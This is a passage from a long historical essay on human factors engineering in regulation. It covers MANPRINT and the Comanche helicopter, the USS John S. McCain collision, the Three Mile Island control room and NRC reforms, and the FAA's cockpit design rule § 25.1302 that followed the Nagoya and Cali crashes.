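The best-known figure for MANPRINT's savings, $3.29 billion, is a projection over twenty years of service for the whole Comanche helicopter, not just its engine. Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn calculated it in 1995 from the records of the manufacturer, Boeing-Sikorsky, and the Army's program office, comparing the Comanche with the older helicopters it would replace. Booher, a former director of the Army's MANPRINT office who made the figure widely known, concedes that the analysis could not always separate MANPRINT's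 contribution from that of reliability and logistics work. The same analysis projected that the design would avoid 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries.

The Army canceled the Comanche in February 2004, before any unit had received it, so the projected savings and avoided deaths never came about. A smaller episode is better evidence of what the program did. The Comanche's first rotor blade design met the government's specification, but the MANPRINT and logistics staff objected that it was hard to maintain and transport. The manufacturers were still competing for the contract and hesitated to spend money on a change that nobody required. They eventually made the change, which took 395 hours of work. Booher's estimate that this avoided $150 million in costs is another projection, but the specialists clearly changed a design that already met the specification.

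### The retreat from military standards

Since 1977, program offices had been required to cut standards down to what each contract needed. In June 1994, Secretary of Defense William Perry went much further, telling the services to specify how a product should perform and leave the design to the supplier. A program could cite a military specification or standard only as a last resort and with a waiver. Perry wanted cheaper weapons and easier access to commercial technology, which by then was often ahead of the military's own.

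He had shown concern for users in 1979, when, as the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, he told a Senate committee that a dangerous communication gap had opened between the developers of weapons and the people who used them, according to GAO. There was also a respectable human factors case for his reform. A standard that barely mentions screens gives little help to people designing them, and the Automation Research Systems handbook had advised the Army to describe the performance it wanted without dictating the design. But a performance specification protects soldiers only if it measures their performance as well as the equipment's, and the Black Hawk's testers had been free to leave the soldiers' performance out.

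The reform treated the two human engineering documents differently. The department kept MIL-STD-1472, which covers the equipment, as a design criteria standard and issued a new revision in 1996. In the same year, it turned MIL-H-46855, which covers the contractor's analyses and tests, into a handbook. Such handbooks carried a notice that they were for guidance only and that contractors did not have to comply with them even if a contract cited them. The department had therefore kept the dimensions but made the analyses and tests optional, although GAO's main complaint in 1981 had been that dimensions were not enough.

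Policy inside the department moved the other way in 1996, when it adopted the Army's approach for all the services under the name human systems integration, according to the U.S. Army page. Britain's defence ministry had already borrowed MANPRINT, which it renamed "Human Factors Integration" in 1993. The American policy gave duties to the government's program managers, but a contractor had to do the work only if a manager wrote it into the contract, and the usual document for that purpose was now a handbook. Todd Weiler, a senior Army official, seemed to recognize this weakness when he told Garamone in 1998 that MANPRINT was "too important to be dependent on personalities".

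The Defense Department dropped the waiver rule in 2005, and in May 2011 it reissued the handbook's requirements as a standard, MIL-STD-46855A. For about fifteen years, buyers had no current military standard for a contractor's human engineering work. MIL-STD-1472 reached revision H in September 2020. Both standards still bind a contractor only when a contract cites them. In April 2022, the department issued a separate instruction on human systems integration, DoDI 5000.95, which covers seven domains, including human factors engineering, and makes program managers responsible for planning the work.

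### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. While transferring the throttle controls between the two touch-screen consoles, the sailors unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, but the steering gear was working and the other console now controlled it.

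The ship began to drift left. The second sailor tried to slow the ship, but the screen was set to control the two propeller shafts separately, and he slowed only the left one. This tightened the turn and took the ship across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors.

The Navy's own report, in November 2017, focused on the crew's errors, their poor knowledge of the consoles, and the captain's decisions. Some sailors on the bridge had come from a cruiser with a different steering system. The captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training on the equipment later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

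The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reported in June 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the sailors' errors more likely. The steering was in a backup mode that allowed one console to take control without any action at the other. The screens also lacked the feedback of a pair of metal levers, which let a sailor see and feel whether both have moved. Some seventy years earlier, the psychologists at Wright Field had worked on controls that pilots could tell apart by touch.

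In August 2019 Rear Admiral William Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programs, announced that destroyers with these consoles would get physical throttles again, with the first installations planned for 2020. He put the touch screens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should", and said that throttles were probably the most common request from the crews the Navy surveyed after the accident.

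Human factors still had a formal place when the ships collided. Human systems integration had been department policy for 21 years, and programs could cite either standard if they chose to. But the consoles had gone into service with a design that made serious errors more likely, and the crews' objection to the throttles led to a design change only after ten people had died. A trial in which ordinary sailors passed control from one console to the other would probably have exposed the problem while it was still cheap to fix.

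## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

In the late 1960s, engineers began planning the control room for the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. They had no requirements comparable to the military's human engineering standards. On March 28, 1979, that reactor had the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power history. Over the next fifteen years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, built up human factors requirements of its own.

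### The valve, the light and the alarms

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. At four in the morning, pumps stopped feeding water to a second circuit that carried the heat away. Pressure around the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept giving off heat and still needed cooling water. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough. It stuck open instead, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

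The control panel had a single red light for this valve. It came on when the control system signaled the valve to open and went out when the system signaled it to close. The light therefore showed the command, not the valve's position. When it went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) point out in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* that a burned-out bulb would have looked the same, and that the panel had no way to test the bulb.

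Another clue was the temperature of the pipe leading from the valve, which was about 280 degrees Fahrenheit, some 60 degrees hotter than the pipes from the neighboring safety valves. But the relief valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators expected a hot pipe, and no procedure specified what temperature was too high. The escaping water also ran into a drain tank, but its gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area. An operator who walked over could read the current values but had no chart of how they had changed.

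A second reading also misled the crew. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core, so operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. As the system lost pressure, steam formed outside the pressurizer, and the pressurizer level stayed high while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, which turned a minor fault into a major accident.

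More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The room had about 750 alarm windows, which the designers had not arranged by priority, and the printer that logged the alarms fell behind and then failed. Malone and colleagues judged that the windows were of no real use to the operators during the first 150 minutes. People who were new to the problem finally worked out that the valve was open, and the crew shut a backup valve behind it. By then the core was severely damaged, although too little radiation escaped to have a detectable effect on physical health.

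### Measuring the room

In August 1979 the NRC hired the Essex Corporation, a Virginia firm where Malone and his colleagues worked, to assess what human factors had contributed to the accident. The team built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam board, and the crew who had been on duty walked through what they had done. The team then checked the panels most involved in the accident against military design criteria.

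On three sections of the main panel, the displays failed 137 of 150 applicable criteria, the controls failed 78 of 110, and the labels failed 62 of 75. (The study's summary gives the label failure rate as 68%, but these counts give 83%.) The valve light did almost exactly what a military rule prohibits, which is to change merely because someone has operated a control rather than because the equipment has changed.

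These percentages are weaker evidence against the designers than they appear. The team used the 1974 edition of the military standard and Army checklists from 1977, but the designers had settled the room's layout by the early 1970s. A checklist also counts a misleading valve light the same as a badly placed label. Malone and colleagues also argue that by the late 1960s researchers had thoroughly studied and published most of what a control room designer needed, including display sizes, lighting and the distances between controls and displays. This argument is stronger, and the first edition of the military standard, from 1968, supports it.

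The comparison with two plants designed in the same years is fairer still, because it shows what other designers achieved under the same rules. A "short operator" here is one shorter than 95% of men.

| | Three Mile Island 2 | Oconee 3 | Calvert Cliffs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays hidden from a short operator at the front panels | 503 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright meters above a short operator's eye level | 115 | 1 | 75 |
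| Different meanings of a red light | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Sampled components whose labels operators had added to or changed | 43% | 34% | 65% |

Calvert Cliffs also had many meters mounted high, but all of them had mirrored scales, which help people read them from an angle. Its labels, however, seem to have needed more correction than those at Three Mile Island.

None of the companies that designed the three rooms employed trained human factors staff. At Oconee, the electric utility designed the room itself, and at Calvert Cliffs the utility led the work and its managers met around a mock-up for 15 to 18 months. The room at Three Mile Island began as a design for a site in New Jersey. When the project moved, the new owner had few people to spare and left the room largely to an engineering firm, Burns and Roe, which did not build a mock-up or analyze the operators' tasks. At Oconee and Calvert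 Cliffs, the utilities that would employ the operators may have supplied some of the attention that human factors specialists would have given. The evidence for this is thin, as the study warns, because it rests on those two plants and on what designers remembered about ten years later.

### How far the operators were to blame

Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the design, procedures and training, not from any deficiency in the operators. The crew does not seem to have been weak, since the shift supervisor had the highest score of all the plant's operators on the latest requalification examination. But the operators lacked the knowledge to diagnose the fault, and better panels would not have supplied all of it. Malone and colleagues also made an exception for two valves that should have been open. Someone had closed them before the shift began, which blocked the emergency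 water supply to the second circuit. The crew did not notice for eight minutes, partly because a maintenance tag covered one of the indicator lights, but no feature of the panel explains why the valves were closed.

The presidential commission, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, divided the blame more evenly. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but attributed that action to poor training, confusing procedures, organizations' failure to learn from earlier incidents, and deficiencies in the control room. It considered such an accident "eventually inevitable" given these problems.

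The commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. It suggested that this was because safety analysts had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which machines must handle because people are too slow. They had paid less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and whose outcome depends on what the operators understand. Roger Mattson, an NRC director, testified that his colleagues had regarded the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of an analysis seemed cautious. On that assumption, analysts had little reason to ask whether the control panel might lead him to make an accident worse.

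### Warnings without a duty to act

Researchers had pointed out the weaknesses of control rooms several times in the 1970s, as Malone and colleagues recount. In 1975 a federal study of reactor safety estimated how likely operators were to make mistakes, including those caused by badly placed switches. That year Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories reviewed the Zion plant in Illinois and found shortcomings in its design, training and written instructions. The electricity industry's research institute paid a team from Lockheed to examine five working control rooms, and the team reported in November 1976 that they compared badly with aerospace. The NRC commissioned another study from the Aerospace Corporation. Both teams saw a need for a human factors design guide for control rooms.

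Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems, warned the company about a similar event at another plant. Operators there had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, but in circumstances where this did no serious harm. The engineer wrote that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other conditions, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. According to the Kemeny Commission, no new instructions followed.

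No rule obliged anyone to act on the control room studies. Malone and colleagues searched federal regulations, 324 titles of NRC guides and hundreds of industry standards to find out what the designers had been required to do. They found that Three Mile Island 2 had met every human engineering standard, mandatory or voluntary, in force between 1967 and 1973. The main federal criterion required a control room from which operators could run the plant safely and keep it safe in an accident, but it gave no guidance on arranging one. In 1975 the NRC gathered its criteria into a plan for reviewing license applications. The plan had 142 criteria for the control room, and none referred to a human factors source.

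Later documents were hardly better. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a recommended practice on control room displays and controls. It advised, for example, that operators should be able to observe displays "readily", without saying from where. Malone and colleagues thought the document was unlikely to have prevented any of the errors in the accident, even if the designers had had it in the 1960s.

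The regulator left control room layout to the utilities, and the utility at Three Mile Island left it to Burns and Roe. The psychologists at Wright Field had at least worked in the same organization as the engineers who ignored them, but the researchers of the 1970s were mostly outside contractors, and their reports went to bodies that had no criteria to enforce.

### From a review of panels to a review of the design process

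The NRC dealt with the valve light first. In 1979 its staff called for a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed, and the agency had operating plants install one. In May 1980 it published an action plan as technical report NUREG-0660. According to Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, the plan drew on seven studies of the accident, whose recommendations overlapped a good deal. Hanauer worked for the NRC but was writing in a personal capacity.

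Under the plan, every company that ran a reactor or was applying to run one had to carry out a detailed review of its control room. The agency published guidelines for these reviews, NUREG-0700, in September 1981, and in December 1982 it set out the minimum that a review had to contain:

1. The company assembled a team from several disciplines.
2. The team analyzed what operators had to do in an emergency and what information and controls they needed for it.
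3. It compared those needs with what the room actually had.
4. It surveyed the panels for departures from accepted human factors principles.
5. It judged which departures were serious enough to correct, chose the corrections, and checked that these solved the problem without creating new ones.

The company then reported to the NRC. NUREG-0700 was only guidance, but the review was compulsory, and the NRC confirmed many companies' commitments in formal orders.

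In January 1982 the NRC also issued a binding rule on design. Before committing to build the control room panels, an applicant had to submit a control room design that reflected "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The rule applied only to a handful of applications then pending for new plants, and the companies canceled all of those projects. It became important in practice later, when the NRC applied the same requirement to new standard reactor designs.

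Companies sought approval for those designs years before construction and did not want to fix the details of screens and computers that would be out of date by the time they built. With no finished room to inspect, the NRC decided to examine how each company would design one. It published its method in 1994 as NUREG-0711, which covers learning from earlier plants, dividing tasks between people and machines, analyzing the tasks left to people, designing the displays, writing procedures, and testing the complete design with crews on a simulator. Later editions of NUREG-0700 remain the source of detailed criteria for displays and controls. The military had similarly separated the design process from the design criteria in 1968, with a specification for contractors' work and a 
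design standard.

Before the accident, the NRC itself had "virtually ignored" human factors engineering, according to an inquiry it commissioned from a Washington law firm. Hanauer wrote that he had seen nothing to convince him that the inquiry was wrong about the causes of the operators' errors. In 1980 the agency set up a Division of Human Factors Safety, though it is less clear how many trained specialists the agency employed before and after. The NRC ended its human factors research program in the mid-1980s and later had to restart it.

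### What a finished room would allow

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, had its own control room, which the owner reviewed before the NRC had approved any guidelines. GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) reports the results. One of the consultants was Julien Christensen, who had redesigned the navigators' plotter at Wright Field in the 1940s. Rehearsals in the real room would have disrupted the plant, so the team built a mock-up and had qualified operators work through both routine procedures and emergencies in it. In the emergencies, the reviewers described only the symptoms and watched how the operators worked out what was wrong.

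Unit 1 had fewer than 350 main process alarms, where other plants often had 700 to 1,000, and few of them were lit in normal operation. But many of its labels were wordy and hard to read. Some meters showed a tank's level in feet or as a percentage, while others showed the flow into it in gallons per minute. Stick-on maintenance tags hid the position of their valves, much as a tag had in Unit 2. Pumps and circuit breakers had identical pistol-grip handles, often side by side. The team recommended handles that operators could tell apart by sight and touch.

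The reviewers concluded that the company could correct virtually all of the general faults with new labels, lines around groups of controls, clearer scales and different handles, without replacing whole panels or moving many controls. The company had an interest in this conclusion because it was defending the control room in a licensing proceeding. The conclusion is still plausible, and plants across the country made many of their corrections this way, which engineers called "paint, tape and label". The Kemeny Commission also thought a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage. It estimated the accident's direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

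Malone and colleagues were more skeptical. They argued that adding individual instruments and procedures would not address the main fault of Unit 2, which was that its designers had never decided what role the operators should have. The plant's developers said that operators were supposed to think and understand the system. A person in that role needs a few vital readings in one place, but they were scattered among panels for separate subsystems, an arrangement better suited to a repairer who has plenty of time. The emergency procedures had the same flaw, since each explained how to handle a particular fault once the operator had identified it. During the accident, the crew had five or six procedures open and tried to match them to the symptoms.

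The plants eventually addressed part of this criticism with changes that could be made in existing control rooms. The NRC required a display that brought together the most important safety readings, and new emergency procedures based on symptoms, so that operators could protect the core before finding the cause.

Other features were much harder to alter. Hanauer observed that in a finished plant, moving a task from people to machines, or the reverse, could require an expensive redesign and distracting changes to training and procedures. For plants already running, the NRC advised establishing clearly who or what did each task, and then deciding whether any change was essential. Moving a control also carries a risk, because an operator who has reached to the same spot for ten years may do so again in an emergency. A review team could therefore reasonably leave a real fault uncorrected.

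### The five tests, for old plants and new

| Test | Before the accident | Plants already built | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | General safety criteria only | Compulsory control room review | Rule on human factors principles |
| Evidence | None on use by operators | Report of faults and corrections | Analyses and simulator trials |
| Power to refuse | NRC, but with no criteria to apply | NRC, through orders and license conditions | NRC, by withholding approval |
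| Specialists | None at the companies interviewed | On the review team | Throughout the design |
| Timing | No human factors review at any stage | After construction, or late in it | Before anyone makes the panels |

The power to refuse was weaker for existing plants than the table suggests. The NRC could in principle order a reactor to shut down, but it was unlikely to do so over confusing labels, and the Kemeny Commission had found it reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licenses. The company was also the first to judge which faults mattered, and it had to pay to correct them.

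New designs come closer to passing all five tests than anything under the military's optional standards. But the NRC acquired these powers just as American utilities stopped ordering reactors, so the strongest version of the requirement applied to plants that hardly anyone was building. For decades, nearly all the country's nuclear operators worked in control rooms whose design had begun before 1979.

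The commission had also warned against relying on rules, because it believed the industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. Three Mile Island 2 had complied with the standards of its time, and so had the operators' training program, almost without exception. A company can make the same mistake with a human factors review if it corrects the items on a checklist without asking whether a crew could recognize a stuck valve. The simulator trials in NUREG-0711 are the best protection against this, because the crew has to find the fault using the displays it will actually have.

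## Cockpit certification: from the 1996 FAA report to a binding rule

Unlike the NRC, aviation regulators had a steady supply of new designs to review. Yet the United States did not adopt a general rule requiring the maker of a large airplane to show that its cockpit helps pilots avoid, notice and correct their own mistakes until 2013. The work behind that rule began after a 1994 accident in Japan.

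### How an airplane design gets its certificate

A company that wants to sell a new large airplane in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The company and the FAA first settle which rules apply, normally those in force on the date of application. Most come from Part 25, the design rules for transport category airplanes. For each rule, the company and the FAA agree on a means of compliance, such as a drawing, an analysis or a flight test. The company then produces the evidence, and the FAA decides whether the design complies, though it delegates many of these findings to outside engineers, often the manufacturer's employees. Anyone who later makes a major change to the design needs an amended or supplemental certificate.

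Before the 1990s, Part 25 dealt mainly with how much work the pilots had to do. One section required the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew, and an appendix listed the tasks and workload factors to consider, including how easily pilots could operate the controls. Crew size mattered commercially because a cockpit for two saved an airline the wages of a flight engineer. Other sections covered particular features. Pilots between 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall had to be able to reach the controls, and the flap and landing gear knobs had to have distinctive shapes, much like those in the story about Chapanis and the B-17. One section required designers to minimize crew errors that could create additional hazards, but it gave little guidance on how.

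Even if a workload analysis shows that two pilots have time for every task, it can miss a knob they are likely to set wrongly. Design-induced pilot error was already a known problem in 1967, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend safety measures but not impose them, published a study of it. But in September 2004, Victor Riley, who helped develop tools for the FAA's certification staff, wrote in Aviation Today that workload was still the regulatory basis for considering human factors in cockpit electronics.

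### Nagoya and Cali

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust increased, and the airplane leveled off above its proper path. The crew then switched on the autopilot, apparently to return to that path. But the autopilot was in go-around mode, so it steered the airplane upward.

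The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend. This did not disconnect the autopilot, which responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, almost to its nose-up limit. For a while the two inputs roughly canceled out, and the crew got no warning of how far out of balance the airplane had become. The captain had noticed the lever and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but they did not manage to. When the captain finally gave up the landing and thrust increased, the nose pitched up steeply. The airplane stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

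In June 1993, after earlier incidents of the same kind, Airbus had already recommended a modification so that a firm push on the column would disconnect the autopilot in this mode. The recommendation was not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet modified this airplane.

The accident near Cali, Colombia, on December 20, 1995, involved a different manufacturer and a different kind of mistake. An American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending at night when the crew accepted the controller's offer of a more direct approach, which left them little time to prepare. They needed a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts marked with the letter R. A pilot typed R into the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the autopilot along it. The first beacon on the list was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The computer stored Rozo only under its full name. A pilot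 selected Romeo without checking it, and the airplane turned toward Bogotá. The crew noticed and turned back, but by then they were among mountains and unsure of their position. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people aboard.

In both accidents the equipment worked as its designers intended, and the pilots made serious mistakes. More training might have helped either crew. But a designer could have foreseen that a pilot might confuse two beacons with the same letter, or push the nose down because he wanted to descend, since both are understandable things to do.

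### What the FAA's team found

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA directorate responsible for large airplanes set up a Human Factors Team. The FAA members were test pilots, engineers, specialists in flight management and airline operations, and one human factors specialist, whom the directorate hired only after the study had begun. NASA sent a human factors specialist, and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which then coordinated European rules, sent test pilots and another human factors specialist. Three researchers from American universities advised the team.

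The team published its findings in June 1996 as the FAA report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*. It covered the automated airliners of Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team had no time for experiments, so it used accident reports, published research and pilots' confidential incident reports, and it met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. Like the accounts that Fitts and Jones had collected, this evidence could not show how often each kind of confusion occurred. The team acknowledged that highly automated airplanes generally had a better safety record than the generation before them.

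The team saw two reasons to act anyway. The accident rate had stayed at about two to three per million departures for twenty years while traffic nearly doubled, so the number of accidents would keep rising unless the rate fell. The team also argued that most accidents have many precursors, including common errors and difficulties in training, and that waiting for the accident wastes this information. This was its reply to people in the industry who had told it many times that a design must be safe because it had never caused an accident.

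Its most consistent finding concerned mode awareness. An autopilot mode determines what the autopilot is trying to achieve, such as a fixed rate of descent or a programmed path. The team heard concern about pilots' awareness of modes on every type of airplane it studied, and found several causes:

- Short codes such as "VNAV PTH" and "VNAV SPD" announced the active mode, on a display where larger graphics for speed and altitude competed for attention.
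- Some modes changed without any action by the pilots. In September 1994 an Airbus A310 near Paris exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, which triggered such a change, and the airplane stalled.
- Similar modes had different names on different airplanes. "Open descent" on the Airbus A320 was nearly the same as "flight level change" on many others.
- On some airplanes a button lit up when a pilot selected a mode, whether or not the mode had engaged. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw.

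Cockpits also had too many modes, sometimes five for descent alone. None of the airlines that discussed this with the team used every available mode. Manufacturers had included each one because at least one airline wanted it, and this made the cockpit more complicated for every pilot.

The team also often heard about "automation surprises", in which the equipment did something the crew did not expect. Pilots commonly asked "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Some of these pilots had thousands of hours in the same type of airplane, so the team concluded that training alone could not solve the problem. Training was still part of the problem, because pilots found the vertical navigation modes the hardest to understand and some airlines left them to learn these modes on passenger flights.

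### A hazard that certification had noticed

The team found that the existing standards had not kept up with technology or with knowledge of human performance. Certifiers examined workload thoroughly but not the errors a design might lead pilots to make. They usually judged the cockpit as a whole during flight tests, near the end of development, when changes were expensive. If they found a problem, the manufacturer sometimes wrote a procedure to work around it. Manufacturers also defended features, often successfully, by arguing that the FAA had accepted them before. They tended to bring in human factors specialists late or in limited roles.

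In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descending toward Strasbourg airport hit a mountain, killing 87 people. By Riley's account, the crew meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the position of a push-button. The button was in the wrong position, so the crew commanded a far steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. In the small window above the knob, the main difference between the two settings was a decimal point.

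According to the FAA team, someone had raised this issue during the A320's certification. The certifiers accepted the design because they expected other displays to make up for any confusion and pilots to monitor their descent. The authorities knew about the feature and could have refused the cockpit, but no standard required Airbus to show what would happen when a pilot made a mistake with it.

The team made 51 recommendations. The most important for certification was that the FAA should require manufacturers' designs to be evaluated for design-induced errors and their consequences. The team also wanted the FAA's certification offices to have human factors specialists with the same standing as specialists in engines or structures.

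### Seventeen years from report to rule

The team had warned that the recommendation on errors would be hard to carry out, because methods of analysis acceptable to both the FAA and industry might take a great deal of time to develop. It had also asked for international standards. In July 1999 the FAA gave the task to the Human Factors Harmonization Working Group, whose members came from industry and from the American, European, British and Canadian authorities. The group delivered its final report on June 15, 2004, and recommended a new rule.

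Meanwhile the FAA relied on guidance. A 1999 policy statement described what a company might put in a human factors certification plan. The FAA's *Factors To Consider When Reviewing an Applicant’s Proposed Human Factors Methods* (2001) then proposed how certification teams should judge a company's evidence. Applicants did not have to submit a plan, and the FAA said the policy was not binding. The agency also said it had not yet written guidance on test plans, how to decide whether a design was acceptable, or the roles of test pilots and human factors specialists.

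This guidance still had some force, because the FAA could attach it to older rules. One of those rules requires manufacturers to mark cockpit controls plainly. Riley reports that when Honeywell introduced a system with icons instead of text labels, the FAA used that rule as grounds to recommend that applicants show the icons did not slow pilots down in certain worst-case situations. The European authorities went further and required a human error analysis for new designs.

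Europe adopted the working group's rule in 2006, through the new European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA did not propose its own version until February 2011, and it published the final rule, § 25.1302, on May 3, 2013. The need for international agreement and workable methods explains the years up to 2004 well, but not the next nine, since the text was ready and Europe was using it. The FAA did not explain this delay in either the proposal or the final rule. One likely reason is that the European rule had made the FAA's much less urgent. American manufacturers sell in Europe and had to satisfy EASA anyway, so the FAA concluded that its rule would bring no additional safety benefit.

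### What § 25.1302 requires

The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the airplane, but not, for example, controls meant only for maintenance crews. The company must consider each item alone and in combination with the others. A new display may be readable and still fail if one of its symbols means something else on the screen beside it.

Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that pilots need for their tasks, so the company must first work out what those tasks are.

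Paragraph (b) sets three conditions for controls and information. First, they must be clear and have a precision that suits the task. Too much precision can be as bad as too little, because a needlessly exact reading is harder to take in. Second, their accessibility must match how urgently, how often and for how long pilots need them, so an emergency control cannot be several menus deep. Third, where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to see the effects of their own actions. The crew at Strasbourg needed the first and third.

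Under paragraph (c), equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously and let pilots intervene. The FAA expects pilots to know what the system is doing and why, but not to know its computer code. Its advisory circular on the rule suggests that displays for automated systems should help pilots answer questions such as "What is it doing?" and "What is it going to do next?", which are nearly the same questions pilots had asked the team in 1996. Regulators applying the paragraph would have had obvious questions about an autopilot that worked against a pilot's push on the controls, as one did at Nagoya. But the circular excludes systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as engine computers.

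Paragraph (d) deals with the errors that remain. Equipment must help crews manage them "to the extent practicable", and the circular describes four ways to do so. The design can let pilots detect an error or recover from it, make its effects evident while leaving the airplane able to continue safely, discourage it with a guard or a request for confirmation, or use system logic to prevent the harm. Practicability also limits how much protection to add, because an engine shutdown switch with too many guards could stop a pilot from shutting down a burning engine in time.

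An error can also be deliberate. If an alarm has often sounded for no reason, a pilot may ignore a real one, and the FAA counts this as an error that the design contributed to. Mitsubishi's aircraft company asked the agency to delete this example, but the FAA kept it.

This was a considerable change from earlier practice. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2011), the FAA admitted that certifiers had sometimes accepted features known to contribute to error because they expected training or procedures to compensate. The FAA said there that this "may be inappropriate", and in its circular two years later called it "often inappropriate".

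### Showing compliance: choosing a beacon

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the keypad of its flight management computer with a touch screen, on which pilots search for a beacon and add it to the route. Under the circular, the company first describes what the screen is for and what pilots will do with it. The description has to cover finding the beacon, telling it apart from others with similar names, checking the new route, activating it and undoing a mistake. Saying that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is not enough.

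The company next judges how integrated, complex and novel the function is, since the FAA expects more rigorous evidence as these increase. The screen is highly integrated because it directs the autopilot, and novel if pilots have not used touch for this before. The company then lists the rules that apply, including the older ones on workload and the placement of controls, and proposes a means of compliance for each:

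| Means of compliance | What it could establish for the touch screen |
|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Parts that match an approved cockpit, such as the map symbols, raise no new problem |
| Design description | How the screen sorts beacons and displays a proposed route |
| Analysis | Which wrong choices are likely, and how pilots could notice them |
| Evaluation | How pilots perform with a mock-up or simulator, usually without an FAA official present |
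| Test | How the screen performs in its final form, with an FAA official present |

The touch screen itself would need testing as well as analysis, because the circular calls for tests of any new type of control in adverse conditions. A pilot who touches the screen accurately in a laboratory may miss the target in turbulence.

Paragraph (d) is the hardest part. The company has to consider errors that crews have already made with comparable equipment, so after Cali it can hardly leave out the choice of a wrong beacon. The computer can reject a beacon that does not exist, but it cannot detect that a pilot who selects Romeo wants Rozo, so the design has to make the mistake visible. The screen might show each beacon's full name and distance, then draw the new route for the crew to check before they activate it. Showing the new route would be weak evidence by itself, because the 757 at Cali already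 displayed a changed route before a pilot confirmed it.

A convincing trial would reproduce the circumstances of the error. Pilots in a simulator could receive a late change of approach during a descent, with two similar beacons in the list, while observers recorded whether anyone chose the wrong one and how soon the crew noticed. The circular warns against reading too much into the result, since the scenario may have been too easy if nobody makes a mistake. If several pilots do, the cause may be the design, an unrealistically hard scenario or poor preparation.

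The circular sets no acceptable error rate and states that doing so is not feasible. An inspector applying the 1964 military standard could measure the space around a warning light, but under the circular the FAA and the manufacturer have to agree on what counts as a good result. The circular urges companies to begin these discussions in the earliest phases of design. They have a strong incentive to do so, since the FAA might otherwise reject a feature they have already paid for, but § 25.1302 does not require them to start early or to employ human factors specialists.

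### Cost, judgment and too few specialists

Six organizations commented on the proposal, and none opposed it. Boeing welcomed the rule, and the main American pilots' union supported it. The union also wanted the text to say that the rule applied in abnormal as well as normal conditions. The FAA replied that it already did.

The sharpest comments came from two smaller companies, Cessna, which makes business jets, and Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics. Cessna called the rule's content "good and valuable" but expected substantial costs for specialists, time and documentation. The FAA answered that Cessna would also seek European approval for any new large airplane and would have to meet the European rule anyway, so harmonizing the two rules added no cost. Cessna did not dispute that the two sets of requirements were similar.

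Garmin's objection was harder to answer. It pointed out that few companies had designed an entirely new airplane since 2006 and that most projects changed existing ones. The FAA replied that a change would cost more only if it was significant enough to trigger the new rule and the company was not seeking European approval. The agency said it had already accounted for such costs in a 2000 rule on modified aircraft. But that estimate can hardly have included the cost of a requirement the FAA adopted thirteen years later, so companies that modified cockpits only for American customers faced a new expense.

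Cessna also feared that "highly subjective criteria" would lead to disagreements between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency. The FAA replied that such disagreements came from having no criteria at all, and that experience would refine the methods. The 1996 team had similarly observed that without objective standards, individual opinions became the standard. The FAA's argument was stronger, although two certifiers who now have to ask the same questions about a display may still disagree about whether it is clear.

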